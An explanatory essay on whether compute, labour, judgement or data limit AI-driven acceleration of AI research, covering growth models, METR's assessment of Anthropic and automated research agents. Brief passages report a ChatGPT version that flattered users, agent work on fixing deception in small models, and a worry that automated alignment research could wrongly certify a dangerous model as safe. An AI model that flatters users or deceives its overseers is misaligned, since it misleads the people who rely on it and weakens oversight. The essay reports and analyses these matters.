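Elasticity of substitution is a measure of how easily one input can replace another. A bakery with one oven gains little from a hundred more bakers, so its elasticity is low. A farmer who can clear a field with either ten labourers or one machine has a high elasticity. Economists often use this formula, here with research labour *L* and experiments *E* given equal weight:

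output = (½ × *E*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity is σ. Suppose experiments (*E*) and labour (*L*) both start at 1, so output is 1, and then labour rises to 100 while experiments stay the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and output becomes 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100), or about 1.98. More labour can shrink only the second term, so output never reaches 2. Amdahl's law gives the same figures for a project that is half thinking. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, and output becomes (½ + ½ × √100)², or about 30. In that case, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments.

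| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

Experiments eventually become the binding constraint if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is 1 or higher. However, an elasticity of 0.9 gives nearly the same result as 1 for the first hundredfold increase in labour, so the ceiling can make little difference for a long time.

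The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Some sceptics apply this figure to AI research, which would mean unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up software progress only about fivefold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from the wider economy imply maximum speeds from 2 to 100 times today's.

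Forethought argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research. AI researchers often test an idea on a small model first, whereas building a tiny washing machine teaches a manufacturer little about making full-sized ones. The factory estimates also come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, while the question here is about increases of a thousandfold or more. Over longer periods, the elasticity seems to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in this way in days instead of decades.

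The factory estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the difference between more workers and better ones is important, because choosing better experiments can help even a laboratory that can't run more of them.

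These are good reasons not to use a number from manufacturing, but they don't establish the right number for AI research. Forethought guesses there is a 10–40% chance of software improvements alone multiplying effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year.

### What AI companies chose to buy

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They estimated wages, staff numbers, computing prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

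Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. Companies will buy much more computing per employee if it can easily replace staff, but only a little more if it can't. The elasticity measures the size of this response. A company with an elasticity of 2 would use four times as much computing per employee (2²), and one with an elasticity of 0.5 would use 1.41 times as much (2^0.5).

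Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate a value of 2.58 from this pattern, which means thinking and computing can easily replace each other.

They then measured experiments by the number of full-size training runs a company could do with its research computing. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of each full-size run rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Instead of saving money by relying more on staff, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as they would if staff couldn't replace it. The new estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity of this kind can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra full-size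 experiments.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, cheaper computing lets them run more experiments every year. But if they have to test ideas at close to full size, each experiment gets more expensive as the models grow.

The data aren't good enough to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for OpenAI in 2024, when the company used a third as much computing for research as for training. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments each company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make their estimate of −0.10 badly wrong.

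The higher estimate isn't secure either. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but when they calculated computing prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line. With equal weights, 0.89 would limit the speed-up to about 300 times, which is still very fast.

Their theoretical result is more useful than their estimates. If the elasticity is above 1, AI can produce an explosion without more chips when λ is larger than β, the same condition as in Jones's equation. If the elasticity is below 1, AI can do so only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

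*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that shortages of computing power for training new models, computing power for running AI researchers, training data or human labour could each hold back AI self-improvement. An AI company would have to divide its limited chips between running more AI researchers and running the experiments they want to do.

### A company with one week to work

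People have no experience of AI researchers that think 50 times faster than humans, but they can imagine human researchers with 50 times less time. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies that each have the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
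| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Typical of a leading AI company | A normal mixture | As good as the world's best 100 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

SlowCorp has an enormous number of chips for its one week, but its staff would struggle to use them well because they would hardly have time to look at one set of results before choosing the next experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if losing so much labour slows a company at least tenfold, gaining even more labour should speed it up by a similar amount. Their best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

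The comparison counts against the view that labour makes no difference, but it doesn't rule out a low ceiling on what extra labour can add. SlowCorp has about 250 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, SlowCorp would make about 125 times less progress than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would make only twice as much. Someone could therefore agree that SlowCorp would do very badly and still expect AutomatedCorp to do only modestly better than NormalCorp.

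Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this possibility, using the example of wheat, which suffers badly from a drought but gains little from a flood. They reply that there is no reason to think today's AI companies have exactly the right balance of labour and computing. Computing used in research had risen more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, and neither input had become useless in that time. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people. The aliens could make the same argument about the limits of faster thinking, and they would be wrong if human companies outperform SlowCorp.

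One critic, in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, objected that total computing had grown but the number of experiments at close to full size had not. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same point. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, yet software progress did not slow. This is strong evidence against the view that only full-size experiments matter. But progress might have continued because larger models made new methods possible. The critic doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 language model, because models that small weren't capable enough for the methods to work.

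Another reply in the same discussion was that AI researchers could settle on a smaller model size and perfect it. They would train each model with perhaps a thousandth of the compute, but could run many more full-size experiments. This would work only if the improvements they found made up for the smaller size.

### Letting the rest of the economy grow

Whitfill and Wu's model keeps the number of chips fixed, but better AI could also help design chips and factories, and the profits could pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects. In that paper's model, research in one industry raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

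In their simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. This weakens the argument that a shortage of chips must stop the loop, since the loop can produce more chips. But a new chip factory takes years to build, and the six-year timeline depends on how quickly improvements in one industry reach the others.

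### Growth in steps

An economy can't really produce an infinite amount in six years. The result comes from a mathematical feature of the models that Ord examines in detail. Most of them use a continuous equation of this kind:

increase in *A* per year = *k* × *A*^*r*

If *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially, so it doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. If *r* is more than 1, *A* becomes infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. For example, if *k* is 1, *r* is 2 and *A* starts at 1, then *A* is 2 after 0.5 years, 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and infinite after one year.

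In this equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, but Ord shows that this isn't true of all equations. If *A* increases in proportion to *A* × log *A*, its growth speeds up forever, but *A* stays finite at every date. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each of them worked slightly better as their number grew, because they learned from each other.

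More importantly, Ord argues that AI doesn't improve continuously. Someone has to design a new system, train it and test it before it can help with the next one. He compares this with a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. With AI, each step might take months.

Suppose each new system's ability equals the previous system's ability plus the square of that ability. Starting from 2, the sequence is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. The continuous version of this rule leads to a singularity, with ability becoming infinite in a finite time. The stepwise version also grows extremely fast, but it remains finite after any finite number of steps. It can reach infinity by a particular date only if it completes infinitely many steps before then.

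Everything therefore depends on generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, from one AI system to its improved successor. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the improvements add up to more than any finite amount.

Far exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies ability by a huge number. If they shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is only about 1.64, and a singularity follows even if every generation adds the same small amount to ability.

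### Solomonoff's doublings

Ray Solomonoff, whose method of prediction AIXI uses, described a simple case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the research behind the doublings. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, the next a quarter of a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, so computers would become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

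Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a quarter of a year, because engineers need at least that long to make and test new chips:

| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum time | Speed with a minimum of 0.25 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |

Once generation time reaches its minimum, there are four doublings a year, so speed grows sixteenfold every year (2⁴). Growth is then exponential again, though far faster than the original doubling every two years. This scenario still overestimates growth, because each doubling under Moore's law has needed more researchers and money than the last, and chips have physical limits.

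Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. The possible loops range from those that take decades, by replacing the machines that print chips, to those that take months, by improving how companies train models, to those that take seconds, by rewriting the software around a finished model. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slower loops also advanced.

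Experiments can hold back progress in Ord's model even if there is no shortage of chips, because a training run takes time as well as computing power, which sets a minimum time for each generation. However, the length of this minimum matters much more than its existence. If each generation doubled ability, a minimum of a quarter of a year would allow sixteenfold growth a year, a month would allow about 4,000-fold growth, and a week would allow growth by a factor of several quadrillion. Better reasoning might shorten the minimum by getting the same information from smaller or shorter training runs, but faster thinking alone could not.

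In Ord's account of how an intelligence explosion might unfold, ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. When generation time approaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth slows as ability nears some upper limit, which could be well below the best that any reasoner could achieve.

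Early measurements couldn't show which path AI was on. A growth rate that keeps rising by the same amount never produces a singularity, though people might expect one if they saw some ability grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord suggests governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that growth doesn't have to be explosive to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

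### What are the models measuring?

In most of these models, *A* stands for efficiency rather than intelligence. It is the number of AI researchers of a fixed quality that a company can run on a given number of chips. Ord says such models describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and that nobody using them has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards their results as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer.

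*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from capability. In its model, better technology lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. If the AI can't do some essential tasks, running more copies of it won't get them done. But the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. Whitfill and Wu focus on computing power but treat all researchers as equally good. Neither model can show how much a better researcher would reduce the need for experiments.

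Economists have reason to avoid intelligence in growth models. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how much better one is than another. For example, if a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.78 every year (10^(100/400)). Whether the program's progress counts as steady or accelerating therefore depends on the scale.

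Ord's theorem gets around part of this problem. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so a singularity on one scale is also a singularity on the other. But some measures, such as the average number of tasks a system completes between mistakes, can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. A system that is right 99% of the time makes an average of one mistake in every 100 tasks. If it improves to 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, although the system gets only one more task in a hundred right.

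METR's widely used time horizon, which rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity. A better system might do much harder work with less computing power. Ord doubts that current AI methods, even with unlimited computing power, would succeed at tasks where nobody has a clear way to rate the answers.

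## Records from AI laboratories: what limits progress in practice

AI companies know how much computing power their experiments use and what their researchers are waiting for, but they publish little of this. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, which had run the timed contests between human experts and AI agents, examine its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D).

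### What METR saw at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

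The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Statisticians find the values that best fit all the scores, then plot *C* over time. METR found that ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

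Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy. If *a* is 1, raising a model's ability from five units above a benchmark's difficulty to six raises its score only from 99.3% to 99.8%, and a few badly written questions could hide that gain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR found the same problem with public models.

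METR guesses that AI help causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the public can't check the rest of its reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying that publishing it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the evidence most relevant to whether thinking or experiments limit AI research.

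### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than growth in computing or other inputs.

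In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

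On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The next day, it amended its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, to say that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The two statements are compatible because the assessment is about a single model, while the filing is about the company's future research.

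The S-1 statement is therefore a forecast. It comes from people who can see the evidence that METR couldn't publish, and the law penalises misleading statements in such a filing. But investors may pay more for a company whose research is speeding up.

### How much more research does a doubling take?

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes from more training compute and better software. Suppose each used to contribute half. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software must improve three times as fast to double the total (½ + 3 × ½ = 2).

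Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If software progress is proportional to √(labour × experiments), tripling progress with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this tenfold labour to giving every researcher ten days of work per calendar day, which is worth more than giving each of them nine assistants.

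If she is right, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments must be above 0.5, because at 0.5 no amount of extra labour could triple software progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that the result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but thinks compute could still hold research back a bit later. With an elasticity of 0.7, for example, tripling software progress would take about 26 times the labour, and progress would then be close to its fivefold ceiling.

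All this assumes that Anthropic didn't greatly increase its compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did, because a company has a strong reason to buy more compute when its researchers can suddenly test more ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments can grow at a different pace. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs triple, progress triples, but labour accounts for only 55% of the acceleration (measured in logarithms). Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, and Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

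His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and he has no figures for what the company did. One could also credit AI with some of the effect of the extra computing, since AI's help made that computing worth buying. But if extra labour is worthwhile only when the company also buys more experiments, it is much weaker evidence that thinking can replace experiments.

Progress can also speed up because people have a good idea. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability have accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. People developed the first reasoning models in 2024, when AI could do little research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for an unusually large jump with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic interviewed the researchers responsible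 and attributed the gains it could identify to human work without significant help from AI. METR likewise thinks that other factors contributed more in late 2025 than they do now.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

In a controlled experiment published in 2023, 95 programmers wrote a simple web server, and those using GitHub's AI assistant finished in about 56% less time. The task was short and new to everyone. In 2025 METR ran a test closer to ordinary work, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

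METR (2026) updated the result in February. Developers who returned from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the time saved, because some developers didn't submit the tasks where AI would have helped most, to avoid having to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers. This kind of experiment is becoming less reliable, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it gets more useful.

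Surveys avoid that problem, but they are unreliable because people can misjudge their own speed by almost 40 percentage points. Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to explain an earlier staff survey and say whether its leaders believed the result. METR (2026) criticised another of Anthropic's surveys because it was small, offered only coarse answer options and counted one missing response as a "no".

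Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate the benefit. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) explains that people spend some of their time on tasks they would have skipped without AI. In one hour, a researcher might make ten charts that would once have taken an eight-hour day. She has worked eight times as fast, but if she would otherwise have made only the two charts that mattered, she has gained much less than a day.

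Faster coding also speeds up only part of research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast at AI companies but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. METR's figure for Anthropic is far higher. Newer models may explain some of the difference. The developer studies can't confirm this, because they measured programmers finishing assigned tasks, and much of research is deciding which tasks to do.

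### Agents that run their own experiments

Some AI agents now do whole research projects, from the idea to the result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to train a strong model using only answers from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score was:

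(result − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude recovered 97% after a total of 800 hours, and Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Their best method worked on small models, but when Anthropic tried it while training one of its full-size models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

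In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small models, including deception and flattery. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while ideas from experienced researchers closed 20%. Twenty-eight researchers had contributed ideas. The agents' methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

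This comparison favours the agents, because they could test a method, see what went wrong and revise it many times. It is better evidence for the value of repeated experiments than for the quality of the agents' initial ideas. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public benchmarks already measured them, so the agents always knew whether they were making progress.

Many questions about AI safety have no such measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model was safe, even if no AI agent was trying to deceive them. The agents would estimate how likely the next model is to be dangerous, and nobody could check that estimate against the right answer before releasing the model.

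### Choosing between proposals

A researcher with more ideas than time has to guess which ones will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill in models by having them choose the better of two proposals for safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50% and could easily score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have had no skill. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

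These models' poor scores are surprising, because they come from companies whose AI has proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. The models may have scored poorly because they lacked practice. A company can train a model on millions of problems with known answers, but it has few records of which proposals led to good research. The test may also be unfair, because it counts expert opinions as the correct answers, and experts have often been wrong about which ideas would work. A better test would have models predict which of two proposals succeeded, using proposals that researchers had already carried out.

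For work on small models with a clear score, the ability to choose good experiments probably isn't scarcer than the ability to run them, because an agent that costs $22 an hour can try a hundred mediocre ideas and keep the best. Good choices are much more valuable when a test occupies thousands of chips for weeks, or when its result doesn't show whether the idea was good. People still make most of those choices. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life".

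### Experiments and final training runs

Few outsiders know how companies divide their computing. Whitfill and Wu put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at a third of its training computing. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing that year, most of it on experiments, trial runs and models it never released, rather than on the final training runs of released models. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can count a large trial run as training even if its purpose is to find out what works.

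Suppose a company uses 80% of its R&D computing for experiments and 20% for final training. If better judgement let it learn the same things from half as many experiments, it could make its final runs three times as large without buying more chips. This is an upper estimate of the savings, because researchers also learn from failed experiments. Still, better reasoning can save far more computing when most of it goes to experiments than when nearly all of it goes to the final run.

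Anthropic is buying computing as fast as it can. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company went from a quarterly profit of $974 million to a loss because it rented extra chips for short periods, and that it has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. Customers use a lot of that computing, so the totals don't show how short of it the researchers are. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

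Researchers have given different answers about what slows their work. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers. More of them saw their main constraint as a shortage of talented people than as a shortage of computing power. The survey came before ChatGPT, when the largest models were far smaller. Wen and colleagues still describe alignment research as having far more promising directions than people to pursue them. In 2024 Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers about automating their work. They expected AI to speed up coding and debugging first, which is roughly what happened.

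### The supply of text

Language models learn mostly from text people have written, and companies have already used much of it. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. In 2024 they estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human text were usable and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If training sets grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the middle of 2027.

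Villalobos and colleagues moved the date partly because web text was more useful than they had expected, and partly because models can learn from the same text more than once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model trained on the same text up to four times learns almost as much as it would from new text each time. After that, the benefit of repetition fades.

Models can also write text for other models, but this can go wrong. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the last. The models lost rare facts and eventually produced nonsense. Others found that keeping the original human text in the training data prevents this. The Chinese company Moonshot AI got more from its text by rewriting it. A model that read ten different versions of the text, each once, scored 28.9% on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 23.8% for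 a model that read the original ten times. The rewriting added no facts, so the whole gain came from learning more from the same information.

A model can produce its own training data by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. In 2025 such practice raised a DeepSeek model's score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any human solutions to copy. This method avoids the shortage of text, but it needs computing power and people to build tasks with reliable checks. That year The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in one year on environments for this kind of practice.

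Learning from verdicts of right or wrong becomes less efficient as tasks get longer. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a second or a week. A model that practises week-long projects may therefore learn very little per hour of computing, unless it can work out for itself which steps went wrong.

The public also supplies data by using AI. The company behind the programming tool Cursor trained it on which of its suggestions programmers accepted, and reported in 2025 that it was making 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. But people don't always approve of what is true or useful. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in 2025 because it flattered users, and said that training on their thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

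AI progress has sped up during the years when text was expected to run short, so a general shortage of data is not limiting AI now. Data is still scarce where nobody can check an answer quickly, such as when deciding which research proposal to fund.

### Which input is scarcest?

If AI help caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, a shortage of researchers' time must have been holding the company back, because the help in effect gave them more of it. Raw ideas were already plentiful, and agents now make them even easier to produce. The main constraint is therefore probably moving towards the computing power to run experiments and the judgement to choose among them.

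Computing seems scarcer than judgement where a small model gives a clear result, because agents can then use almost any number of chips productively. In open-ended research, judgement is more likely to be the constraint. A laboratory with unlimited chips could run every proposal in *TASTE*, but someone would still have to decide which results mattered. Poor choices also worsen a shortage of computing by wasting it, and that waste does more harm when computing is already scarce.

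A company could measure whether computing or skill at choosing experiments is scarcer by giving some teams twice as much computing, letting its best researchers choose the experiments for other teams, and comparing what the teams discover. Anthropic may already have records that come close to this comparison. If so, they would be among the details about bottlenecks that METR saw but couldn't publish.
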